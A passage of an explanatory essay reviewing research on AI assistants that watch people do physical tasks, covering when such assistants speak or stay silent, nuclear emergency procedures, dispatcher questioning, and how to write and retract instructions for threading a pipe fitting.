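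The models tended either to talk too much or to stay silent when they were needed. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the better balanced, wrongly stayed silent at 22% of all test points and spoke needlessly at 19%. The models also did worse when they had to build on their own earlier messages instead of a correct record of the conversation. On a sample of 100 videos, Doubao's share of wrong silences rose from 6% to 51%.

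### How a timer beat the models

*Speak When You See It* (Chen, November 2026) compared the published results on another benchmark, Ego-MC-Bench, with those of a timer that does not use the video. The benchmark uses recordings of people cooking while a human coach comments. The timer raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and marks the step complete at 30 seconds. It scored a mistake F1 of 0.373, while the best published result was 0.27.

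The timer benefits from how the benchmark scores alarms. An alarm is correct if it comes within 15 seconds of an annotated mistake, regardless of its message, so one alarm at 25 seconds catches any mistake annotated between 10 and 40 seconds into the step. The timer also gives only one alarm per step, whereas the benchmark prompts a model to check for mistakes every five seconds, which creates many chances for a false alarm. On a related cooking dataset, one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, raised false alarms in many correctly done steps, and in 83% of those steps it did so at the first check. The timing of mistakes in that dataset is also easier to predict, because 91% of the annotations are exactly at the end of a step.

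The timer would be useless as an assistant, since it interrupts every step and confirms none of them in time. Chen therefore worked out the best combinations of mistake detection and correct confirmation that rules without video could achieve. None of the 18 published results he compared was better than these combinations. He found much the same for the timing scores in GuideMe, where an assistant that never spoke would have matched or beaten 11 of the 13 models. Predictability may also explain part of the gap that Liu and colleagues found between instructions and errors, because an assistant can predict the next instruction from the recipe but not a mistake.

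Chen's remedy is to train a model on pairs of moments that have the same elapsed time but differ in how the task is going. In one pair, both moments come 20.5 seconds into a step of the same recording, but one step has just finished and the other has 87 seconds left. Because the person, the kitchen and the elapsed time are the same, the model has to learn from what is happening in the video. Similar pairs match a moment when someone has made a mistake with one when the work is going well.

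A small model trained this way on 209 videos confirmed 59.0% of the correctly done steps on Ego-MC-Bench in time, compared with 30.4% for a published model built on the same base. When Chen gave his model test pairs with equal elapsed times, it picked out the finished step in at least 90% of them and the mistake in about 76%. It did much worse when he swapped in a video of someone else, which suggests that it was using the video.

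The training helped less with catching mistakes. Recall on Ego-MC-Bench was only 0.18, and adding the pairs with either no mistake or with an unfinished step lowered mistake F1 from 0.337 to 0.246, mainly because the model raised fewer alarms. Chen checked 25 alarms scored as correct and found that in 13 of them the model had named a different mistake from the annotated one.

Based on these figures, a user should read little into an assistant's silence. An assistant that catches 18% of mistakes stays silent after the other 82%. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that she has made a mistake. Even if the assistant never gave a false alarm, its silence should lower her estimate only to about 8%. If she takes silence as approval, she will lower it much further than she should.

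### Simulated cooks with scheduled mistakes

Another limitation of recorded videos is that the person on screen can't respond to the assistant. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the person with a language model that controls a character in a simulated kitchen, apartment or phone settings menu. The simulated users vary in skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance of interruptions. At scheduled points, the simulator makes them commit errors such as skipping a step, adding the wrong ingredient or plating raw food. The assistant sees what the user sees and can help only by talking.

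Zheng and colleagues tested 17 models. The most capable were Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The others were two live voice models, Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Realtime 2.1, and ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

With Claude Opus 5.5, simulated users finished 53.5% of tasks in time, the best average of any model, though Gemini 4 Argon did almost as well. Users with Opus finished 89.3% of the phone tasks and 57.1% of the cooking tasks, but only 14.2% of the household tasks, such as loading a dishwasher and putting food away.

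In these runs, every assistant replied after the same short delay. Zheng and colleagues then repeated the cooking and household tests with each model's real response time, while the user kept working.

| Assistant | Cooking tasks finished in time, short delay | With real delay | Cooking errors detected, short delay | With real delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1% | 31.8% | 86.0% | 64.2% |
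| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9% | 33.1% | 80.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.4% | 29.8% | 77.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.9% | 30.0% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2% | 28.4% | 80.4% | 63.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7% | 42.7% | 60.5% | 60.7% |

With the delay, Opus detected about a quarter fewer errors. Some warnings arrived after the user had gone ahead, so the task failed or the user needed extra steps to recover. Muse Glimmer, a much weaker model by most measures, detected no fewer errors with the delay and finished more tasks in time than Opus. Yet only 29% of its responses in the cooking test passed the check for factual accuracy. Users can evidently finish many tasks with an assistant that is often wrong about what is happening, so a high completion rate isn't evidence that the guidance is accurate.

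The simulated users also differ from real ones in knowing about their mistakes. When a scheduled error begins, the simulator gives the user model a private description of it and has the model judge whether the assistant has identified the mistake. A real person who misreads a stiff joint doesn't know that anything is wrong and may reject a correct warning because the joint feels as she expected. The detection figures may therefore be a fair measure of how well the assistant identifies mistakes, but the simulation can't show how often people would accept a warning that contradicts their reading of the material.

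Zheng and colleagues compared the simulated cooks with 45 people who used the same kitchen simulator. The two groups made similar kinds of errors, but the simulated cooks spoke to the assistant much more often. Real people would probably report fewer oddities to an assistant that relies on users to mention them.

The researchers also trained a small model in the simulated kitchen, penalizing it for false alarms. Users then finished 42.2% of tasks in time, up from 33.3%, but the share of errors the model detected fell from 49.0% to 34.9%. The test was small and the results varied between runs, but gains also came with fewer detected mistakes in Chen's experiment. If designers focus mainly on reducing interruptions, they may end up with assistants that are pleasant to work with but seldom catch mistakes.

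### When a warning is still useful

A warning can come too early as well as too late. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, studied recordings of people doing tasks while a human instructor watched remotely through a camera and advised them. For each piece of unprompted advice, the researchers marked three points: the first sign that the user might need help, the point when the evidence was enough to be sure, and the last point when speaking would still be useful. The intervention window runs from the first point to the last.

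For a pipe fitting, the first sign might be binding in the first quarter turn. The evidence is sufficient once the user backs the fitting off, restarts it by hand and feels it bind again. The last useful moment is just before turning it with the wrench damages the threads. The window could last a few minutes if she is working with her fingers, or a few seconds if the wrench is already on the fitting.

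Zhao and colleagues give full marks to advice that arrives when the evidence becomes sufficient. Advice at the first sign scores 0.3, and advice after the last useful moment scores zero. Advice halfway between the point of sufficient evidence and the last useful moment still scores about 0.84. The researchers fitted this curve to three people's ratings of differently timed versions of the same advice.

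The curve may give too little weight to the first sign of trouble when a step can cause permanent damage. Even a small chance of a crossed thread justifies a two-minute check. An assistant shouldn't say at the first stiff turn that the thread is crossed, but it could reasonably ask the user to stop and check. A single score for all early advice doesn't distinguish between that request and a premature diagnosis.

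Human instructors averaged 0.92 for necessary unprompted advice on one set of recordings and 0.88 on the other. The researchers' assistant scored 0.05 and 0.06, and Gemini 3.8 Live scored 0.06 and 0.02. The comparison favours the humans because the researchers defined the windows around advice the instructors had given, but this seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

Much of the difficulty is deciding when to speak. When Zhao and colleagues told Gemini the moments at which advice was needed, its score on the first set rose from 0.06 to 0.26. Describing the relevant action or state as well raised it to 0.35. All the assistants performed poorly when the user had made an error or got stuck. They also performed poorly when the right response was to ask the user a question, which an assistant that can't feel the joint needs to do well.

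The scoring also accepts remarks such as "Nice" when the user would have carried on correctly anyway. Between people, such remarks mostly signal that the other person is listening. But an assistant that can't tell whether a thread has started straight would, by saying "nice" after a stiff turn, be giving reassurance that the user never asked for.

### What a camera cannot see

Better timing and faster models would not let an assistant detect how hard the user is pushing. Most of these benchmarks leave out force. Zheng and colleagues' simulator tracks which objects are open, closed, inside or on top of one another, so it can't represent a part that is in the right place but badly seated. Zhao and colleagues excluded advice that relied on anything the instructor couldn't have learned from the camera, the conversation or the task instructions. This makes the test fair for a camera-based assistant,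 but it can't measure what the assistant misses without a sense of touch.

An assistant can learn about force from the user's words, from sound or from an instrumented tool. Words are easy to collect but depend on what the user thinks is worth mentioning. A microphone might pick up a click or a crack, but a screw can cross-thread almost silently. An instrumented tool can measure the force directly, so the user doesn't have to notice or interpret anything.

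Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening Using a Connected Torque Wrench*, tested an augmented-reality headset with 34 members of their laboratory's staff. Each person tightened screws to specified torques twice, once with paper instructions and once with the headset. The same wrench measured the torque both times. With paper instructions, people entered the target torque in a phone app and wrote down the results. The headset pointed to the next screw, tracked the wrench's position and sent the wrench the right torque setting.

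With paper instructions, 23 of the 34 people made at least one mistake. With the guided tool, nobody did, and the average time fell from 10 minutes 23 seconds to 5 minutes 39 seconds. The mistakes were tightening screws in the wrong order, choosing the wrong screw and forgetting to change the torque setting. The tool's design largely prevented these, which makes its zero result less surprising. Fau and colleagues also excluded data affected by software crashes or by the headset shifting on the wearer's head.

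The experiment did not include crossed threads, because the researchers had put all the screws in place beforehand. Their system accepted a screw, and displayed a green cylinder over it, when the wrench was in the right position and the torque had reached its target. A cross-threaded screw can also reach that torque, so the system would probably have missed the fault and displayed the green cylinder over a ruined joint. The participants were also less careful about the torque values with the headset than with paper, and tracking problems sometimes led them to overtighten a screw.

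### Torque and angle

A tight joint and a cross-threaded one can give the same torque reading, but a plot of torque against the screw's rotation angle often shows the difference. When a machine screw is threaded correctly, it turns easily on its way down the hole, so the plot stays low and fairly flat until the head meets the surface. The screw can then hardly advance any further, and the torque rises steeply. If the thread is crossed, the torque rises while the head is still well above the surface.

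The M5 screws in Fau and colleagues' experiment were 8 millimetres long. A standard M5 screw advances 0.8 millimetres per turn, so one that long needs about ten turns to go all the way in. If the wrench reaches a target of 3 newton metres after only two turns, the head is still 6.4 millimetres above the surface. Something other than the head is resisting, and a crossed thread is a likely cause. A tool that recorded both torque and turns could be set to accept a joint only if it reached the target torque after about the right number of turns.

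| Joint | First turns | Later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sound machine screw | Low torque | Steep rise when the head meets the surface |
| Crossed thread | Torque rises almost at once | Reaches the target several turns too early |
| Thread that strips during tightening | Often looks normal | Torque levels off or falls while the screw keeps turning |
| Sound tapered pipe fitting | Low torque | Gradual rise as the taper tightens |

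Dirt, thread sealant or a locking insert can also cause an early rise in torque, so the plot is a good reason to back the screw off and look, but it doesn't prove that the thread is crossed. A pipe fitting is harder to judge than a machine screw because its torque rises gradually even when the joint is sound. The tool also has to count from the first turn, but people usually start a screw with their fingers, so a crossed screw may already be two turns in when the wrench begins recording.

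Few people have a wrench that records torque and angle, but anyone can make a rough version of the plot by counting how many turns a screw makes before it becomes hard to turn. An assistant can ask for that number.

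## Instructions that say what should and should not be felt

Counting turns is of little use unless the user knows which count is a bad sign. An instruction can include that count in advance, along with what to do if it occurs. Nuclear plants have written their emergency procedures this way for decades.

### Procedures with two columns

*Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984) is an emergency procedure from the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. Its left-hand column lists each action and the response operators should see. The right-hand column, headed "Response not obtained", lists what to do if they don't. The procedure begins just after the reactor should have shut down, or "tripped".

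| Action and expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| Verify that the reactor has tripped: the lights for fully inserted control rods are on, the trip breakers are open, and the neutron flux is decreasing | Trip the reactor by hand. If it will not trip, go to the procedure for a reactor that fails to shut down |

Operators work down the left-hand column as long as the expected responses appear. When one is missing, they try the remedy in the right-hand column. If the remedy works, they return to the left-hand column. If it fails, they switch to a different procedure written for that failure.

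The three signs in this step come from different parts of the plant. The breakers can be open while a control rod is stuck, but falling neutron flux shows that the chain reaction is dying down. The lamp that misled the operators at Three Mile Island showed only that a valve had lost power, not whether it had closed.

In step 20, operators check that the same type of relief valve is closed. If it is open when the pressure is too low to justify that, they close it by hand. If it won't close, they close a backup valve in the same line, and if that fails too, they go to the procedure for a loss of coolant. In step 31, they check the tank that collects whatever the relief valves let out. The step lists normal ranges for the tank, such as a level between 50% and 86%, and a limit of 140°F (60°C) for the pipe leading to it. A valve that looks closed on the panel but is leaking should push these readings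 out of range.

From the instruction "It will feel stiff", the user learns what to expect but gets no alternative if the stiffness comes too early. Adding what should not be felt helps only if people can tell that the expected response is missing, and trained operators sometimes can't.

### When the procedure does not fit the event

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysed 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants. The researchers designed the emergencies so that the crews would have to work some things out for themselves.

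In one emergency, eight crews had lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve was also leaking. To restore the supply, the crews released steam, which cooled the reactor's water and made it shrink. They therefore expected the water level and pressure to fall, and the early signs of the leak looked the same. Three crews explicitly attributed the fall to the cooling. Because cooling would cause a fall anyway, the fall gave them almost no evidence about whether there was a leak.

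Later, the level began to rise while the pressure kept falling. A leak at the top of the tank could explain that combination, as at Three Mile Island, but cooling couldn't. Five of the eight crews identified the leak, three of them from this combination. The steam was collecting in another tank, and one of the five crews closed the backup valve before that tank burst. One of the other three crews saw the level rise, the pressure fall and the collecting tank burst, but treated these as separate problems and never found the leak.

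Crews also had to decide when to ignore the literal wording of a step. In another emergency, one step was to check whether the pressure in the plant's steam generators was "stable or increasing". The check was meant to detect a broken steam generator, but deliberate cooling also lowers the pressure. Operators learn in training to count a fall they are causing themselves as "stable". Six crews reached the step with the pressure falling, and five decided to carry on. They could do this because they knew what the step was for. A novice who doesn't know why a fitting should turn freely at first can't tell which exceptions are harmless.

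Procedure writers can include branches only for failures they foresee. In one emergency, a suitable procedure existed, but the steps crews were following did not always lead them to it. In another, one step was to close valves that crews had just opened to restore the cooling water. All eight crews that reached this step skipped it. One supervisor said, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again."

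Roughly one crew in ten failed to find the source of the trouble. Roth and colleagues point out that the procedures would eventually have led even these crews to protect the reactor's core. A good procedure can therefore limit the damage when people misunderstand what is happening, although in this case the plant's condition would have worsened considerably first.

### Vague limits and fixed limits

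During the emergency with the leaking relief valve, a caution allowed the crews to start the emergency pumps by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions did degrade, but most crews didn't realise they were free to act. Only four of the eight crews read the caution aloud, and nobody mentioned it when discussing what to do. Afterwards, six crews said they had thought they had to wait for an explicit criterion. One such criterion was a water level below 40% in the reactor vessel, and the lowest level any crew reached was well above that.

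Starting the pumps could have delayed the recovery of the cooling water, so waiting was not clearly wrong. But the wording did little to help crews decide. At the other plant, some crews counted a much milder change as a degraded condition. Licensed operators disagreed about what "degrade" means, so we can hardly expect a novice to know how much resistance is "slight".

A fixed limit avoids this ambiguity but can be wrong for the situation. In a similar emergency at the second plant, crews were supposed to start the emergency pumps if the water level in one tank fell below 4%. Five crews reached that limit, but the level had fallen only because the water shrank as it cooled, and there was no leak. Three crews correctly decided not to start the pumps, one didn't consider the rule, and one followed it, which risked delaying the recovery or losing the cooling water again.

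Another limit in the same procedure, on how close the reactor's water could get to boiling, worked much better. Only the two crews with a continuing leak reached it, and both had earlier attributed their falling pressure to cooling. One crew noticed that it had reached the limit and started the pumps, so the rule worked despite the crew's mistaken explanation. When the exercise ended, the other crew's supervisor still had not noticed that they had reached the limit, although his colleagues had read him the figures.

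Two crews are too few to show how reliable the second limit is, but the contrast suggests that a stop rule should use a sign that seldom appears when the work is going well. For a tapered pipe fitting, "Stop if it binds in the first turn" is a much better rule than "Stop if it gets stiff", because every good joint gets stiff eventually.

### Procedures on a computer

With a paper procedure, the supervisor reads out the steps and asks colleagues for the instrument readings. A computerised procedure can show the supervisor those readings directly. This saves work, but the supervisor has less reason to talk to the people at the instruments, who might have noticed something inconsistent.

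The NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002) describes crews from the Swiss plant Beznau training on such a system. The crews liked it, and it reduced their workload. The plant had the other operators use the time saved to assess the reactor independently, with different displays. The researchers thought this might make the crew more likely to catch errors if its members told each other what they saw. The report gives a few examples of crews correctly overriding the path the computer was taking, but these can't show how often crews would fail to do so. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye were still discussing how automated procedures might affect safety in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (2024).

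Someone repairing a sink can give the assistant a similar independent check, as long as she has some idea of what a good joint is like from a source other than the assistant.

### Error information in manuals

Technical writers use the term "error information" for the parts of a manual that help readers notice a likely mistake, understand it and recover from it, such as the right-hand column of a nuclear procedure. This information works best close to the step where the mistake happens, because people who don't know they have gone wrong won't look in a troubleshooting chapter.

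The Dutch researchers Ard Lazonder and Hans van der Meij tested the idea in 1995 with novices learning to use a word processor, and reported that error information helped the novices learn to correct their mistakes. In a word processor, though, a mistake stays on the screen and the learner can usually undo it. Someone with a pipe fitting may have to recognise the mistake by touch, and each attempt can damage the thread.

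### When gasping looks like breathing

Emergency dispatchers rely on callers to report physical signs over the phone, and callers can misread them. A person whose heart has just stopped may gasp for several minutes. If the dispatcher asks "Is he breathing?", a caller who sees the chest move may well mistake the gasps for normal breathing and say yes. The dispatcher may then not start CPR instructions.

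Dispatchers therefore usually ask whether the person is awake and whether he is breathing normally. If the answer to both questions is no, they assume his heart has stopped and coach the caller through chest compressions. The word "normally" matters because it prompts the caller to mention noisy or widely spaced breaths. If the caller is unsure, some dispatchers time the gaps by having the caller say "now" at each breath. The caller only has to report when each breath happens, and the dispatcher, who knows what normal breathing sounds like, makes the judgement.

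These questions help, but dispatchers still miss a substantial minority of cardiac arrests, and gasping is a common reason. Some callers say the breathing is normal because they have nothing to compare it with. When in doubt, dispatchers lean towards starting compressions, because these seldom seriously injure someone whose heart is beating, while a delay can kill someone whose heart has stopped.

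An assistant can divide the work in the same way. It can ask a novice plumber "How many turns did it make before it got stiff?" instead of "Does it feel normal?", because she can count turns but can't judge what feels normal. However, a dispatcher can also hear the breathing over the telephone, while a chat assistant has only the user's description.

### Questions during the work

*From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025) tested whether short questions make people think more about what they are doing. Sixteen novices made pour-over coffee and assembled a simple circuit while an augmented-reality headset displayed the instructions. In one of the two tasks, each person also saw questions below some of the steps. The questions challenged an assumption, connected the step to the final result or asked what would happen under different conditions.

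People scored higher on a quiz about a task when they had seen the questions. They also looked up about 54% of the available explanations, compared with 32% without the questions. Success rates were 94.8% with the questions and 68.8% without, but this difference was not statistically significant. (With 16 attempts in each condition, the first figure was probably 15 out of 16, or 93.8%.)

The instructions contained no planted errors, so the study can't show whether such questions help people notice bad advice. Participants trusted the instructions highly, with average ratings of 4.94 out of 5 for the coffee and 4.5 for the circuit. Two participants said, "I never doubted it before I failed the task." One of them had at first wondered how to connect the parts of the circuit, but he forgot his question once the steps were going smoothly. A question from the headset at that point might have reminded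 him of his doubt.

The wording and timing of a question affect whether people tolerate it. In an earlier design study, nine people tried eleven kinds of prompt. Most disliked being told to pause and reflect, which one called "a bit bossy". They often ignored questions asking them to assess their own understanding, but liked brief questions about whether the current step would affect the result. An assistant should therefore ask about the joint rather than ask "Do you understand?", which is likely to get no useful answer.

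### Explaining what an error affects

A user who has made a mistake also needs to know where it is, what it will affect and how soon she must deal with it. In *RegulAR*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a headset assistant that tries to explain these things. Before the task, a language model turns the written instructions into a diagram of which steps depend on which others. During the task, a second model looks at images from the headset's camera every five seconds and compares them with the diagram. If it finds an error, the assistant explains what happened, why it matters and how to recover.

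In one test, a user added cocoa powder to a scrambled-egg mixture. RegulAR explained what it would do to the mixture and told the user to start again from cracking the eggs. A simpler assistant without the diagram said only that there had been an error.

Twelve people used both assistants, one to make scrambled eggs and the other to make a scented candle. They rated several kinds of support on a scale from 1 to 7.

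| Support for understanding | RegulAR | Assistant without the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error was | 5.92 | 4.08 |
| What it would affect | 6.25 | 3.92 |
| How urgent it was | 5.83 | 4.17 |

These differences were statistically significant, but the ratings only measure how well supported participants felt. Ye and colleagues did not measure whether participants recovered faster or left fewer errors uncorrected. Six of the 12 said some help arrived too late. The camera also can't see conditions such as temperature, so RegulAR would have the same difficulty with a crossed thread as other camera-based assistants.

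The diagram reduced false alarms about skipped steps from 45 with the simpler assistant to five with RegulAR. The published recall figures imply that the simpler assistant also caught about 12 steps that people really had skipped, so nearly four in five of its skipped-step alarms were false, compared with about one in four of RegulAR's. People soon learn to ignore an assistant that is usually wrong, and a true warning can get lost among other alarms. In one of the emergencies Roth and colleagues studied, six of 11 crews were unaware of an important alarm that had sounded among many others.

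RegulAR tries to avoid overwhelming the user by making serious errors more prominent. It gives each affected action a score *r*, which is the action's importance in the diagram multiplied by the estimated risk, and combines the scores as follows:

impact = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

For example, if an error affects two actions with scores of 0.3 and 0.2, its impact is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. So several small problems can add up to a prominent warning, but the total never exceeds 1.

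This method's weakness for repairs is its measure of importance. An action counts as important if many others depend on it and much of the task remains. In a straight chain of ten actions, the first has an importance of 1 and the last at most 0.05. Tightening the final screw would therefore produce a faint warning, even if one turn too many would crack the part. A repair assistant should also consider whether the user can undo the step.

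### The parts of a good step

iFixit's *ModRetro M64 Disassembly* explains how to take apart a games console. After removing four screws from the bottom, the reader lifts the front edge of the shell and is told, "You will encounter slight resistance." This is probably true and will reassure someone who is afraid of breaking the clips. But a shell with one screw still in it would also resist, and the step, like most such instructions, doesn't include a way to tell the difference or a point at which to stop.

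A better version might tell the reader to count the four screws first. It could then say that the edge should come free a little at a time, and that if one corner stays fixed while the rest lifts, she should stop and look for a screw there. The same guide does better elsewhere. It explains that a light bar will resist because it is press-fit, and it tells the reader to check that a small linkage is seated with its flap facing inward. She can check the flap by eye instead of by feel.

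A good instruction for work that could cause damage would have five parts. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and nobody seems to have tested all five together.

| Part | Example for the pipe fitting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected feel, with a limit | It turns easily for two turns, then tightens gradually | Nuclear procedures use limits on instrument readings. Applying them to touch is an inference |
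| The wrong state that feels similar | A crossed thread is tight too, but from the first turn | Error information has helped people learn software. Its value for touch is an inference |
| Discriminating check | Unscrew it and start again with the fingers | Timing breaths is a comparable check in emergency calls. Its use here rests on how threads work |
| Stop rule | Stop if it binds before two turns | Fixed limits both helped and misled crews in simulators |
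| Neutral question before any reassurance | How many turns did it make before it got stiff? | Questions improved understanding in a headset study. Nobody there tested them against false reassurance |

Giving every step all five parts would make the instructions tedious, and users would start to skim. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" accompanied every instruction and changed nothing, which suggests that a warning loses its value when it is always there. The full form is best kept for steps that are hard to undo and where a bad result can feel like a good one. When replacing a tap, that might be two or three steps out of 20.

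A stop rule will also interrupt sound work. On the illustrative figures used earlier, about 18 fittings in 100 would bind in the first turn, and half of those would be sound. Restarting those nine sound joints by hand would add 18 minutes in total, while a single stripped thread would add 50. Stopping would not be worthwhile if the check were slow or the damage trivial, so people would be right to ignore an assistant that made them dismantle a bookcase at every creak.

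### The fitting instruction, rewritten

Instead of "Screw the fitting in clockwise. It will feel stiff", the assistant could write:

> Don't use the wrench or put sealing tape on the threads yet. Hold the fitting straight against the pipe and turn it anticlockwise with your fingers until you feel it drop slightly. This lines up the threads. Then turn it clockwise, still with your fingers. It should turn easily for the first two turns and then tighten gradually. A crossed thread also feels tight, but it usually binds in the first turn, and the fitting may lean to one side. If it binds before two full turns, stop and unscrew it. Otherwise, stop when your fingers can't turn it any further. Either way, tell me how many turns it made and whether it sits straight before you go on.

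This version is much longer than the original, but most of the added words describe things the user can count or see. It limits the force by keeping the wrench out of her hand rather than by using the word "slight", which also makes a mistake less serious. Strength still varies, and a user with weak or painful hands may have to stop early on a sound joint. The number of turns she reports will help the assistant allow for that.

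The check is more informative without tape, because tape can make even a sound joint stiff at the start. Once the fitting has passed, the user unscrews it, applies the tape and starts it again by hand. The assistant should tell her that it will now feel a little tighter. This is safer than the original "it will feel stiff" because she has just felt how the bare threads run and can compare the taped joint with them.

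An assistant that waits for signs of trouble must speak within what Zhao and colleagues call the intervention window, which may last only a few seconds once the wrench is on the fitting. An instruction given before the step doesn't depend on the assistant noticing trouble in time.

The assistant may not know the right limit. Two turns is reasonable for many tapered pipe threads, but some fittings seal with a washer or a compression ring instead. A made-up number would be worse than none, because the user would treat it as a standard. If the assistant can't identify the fitting, it should say that it doesn't know how many turns to expect and ask for a photograph or the markings on the part. It could also suggest screwing the old fitting back on by hand and counting the turns for comparison, although worn threads may turn more easily than new ones.

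### When the user reports stiffness

Suppose the assistant had given the original instruction, and the user now writes, "It's stiff but moving." The assistant shouldn't yet call this normal or a fault. It could reply, "Please stop turning for a moment. How many turns did it make before it got stiff? Does it sit straight on the pipe? Have you used the wrench?"

These questions don't suggest which answer would be good. "It was fine at first, wasn't it?" would invite her to agree, and "It's only stiff near the end, right?" would be worse.

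She says it was stiff from the start, she can't tell whether it is straight, and she has used only her fingers. The assistant should openly withdraw its advice: "I told you it would feel stiff. That was wrong for the first turn, so please ignore it. A fitting that starts straight usually turns easily at first. Unscrew it and look at the first threads on both parts. If none are torn or flattened, start it again with your fingers and tell me how far it turns."

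Saying which sentence was wrong matters more than apologizing. If the assistant only added a new step, she might still believe that good joints are stiff from the start, and she would explain away the next warning too. No study described here has tested retracting a statement this way during a repair, so the benefit is an inference from how the original sentence causes harm.

If the fitting now makes three easy turns before it tightens, the assistant can tell her that a fitting turns this way when it has gone on straight. It should add that this doesn't show whether the joint is watertight, so she should check for drips when the water is back on. If the fitting binds again at the same point, the assistant should tell her not to use the wrench. The threads may be damaged or the two parts may not match, and the assistant can't tell which from a description. She could take both parts to a plumbing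 shop and try them against new ones.

The assistant asks about the wrench because a part that restarts easily by hand may still be threaded incorrectly if force has cut new threads. If she had already used the wrench, the assistant should ask her to inspect the threads first and replace any visibly damaged part.
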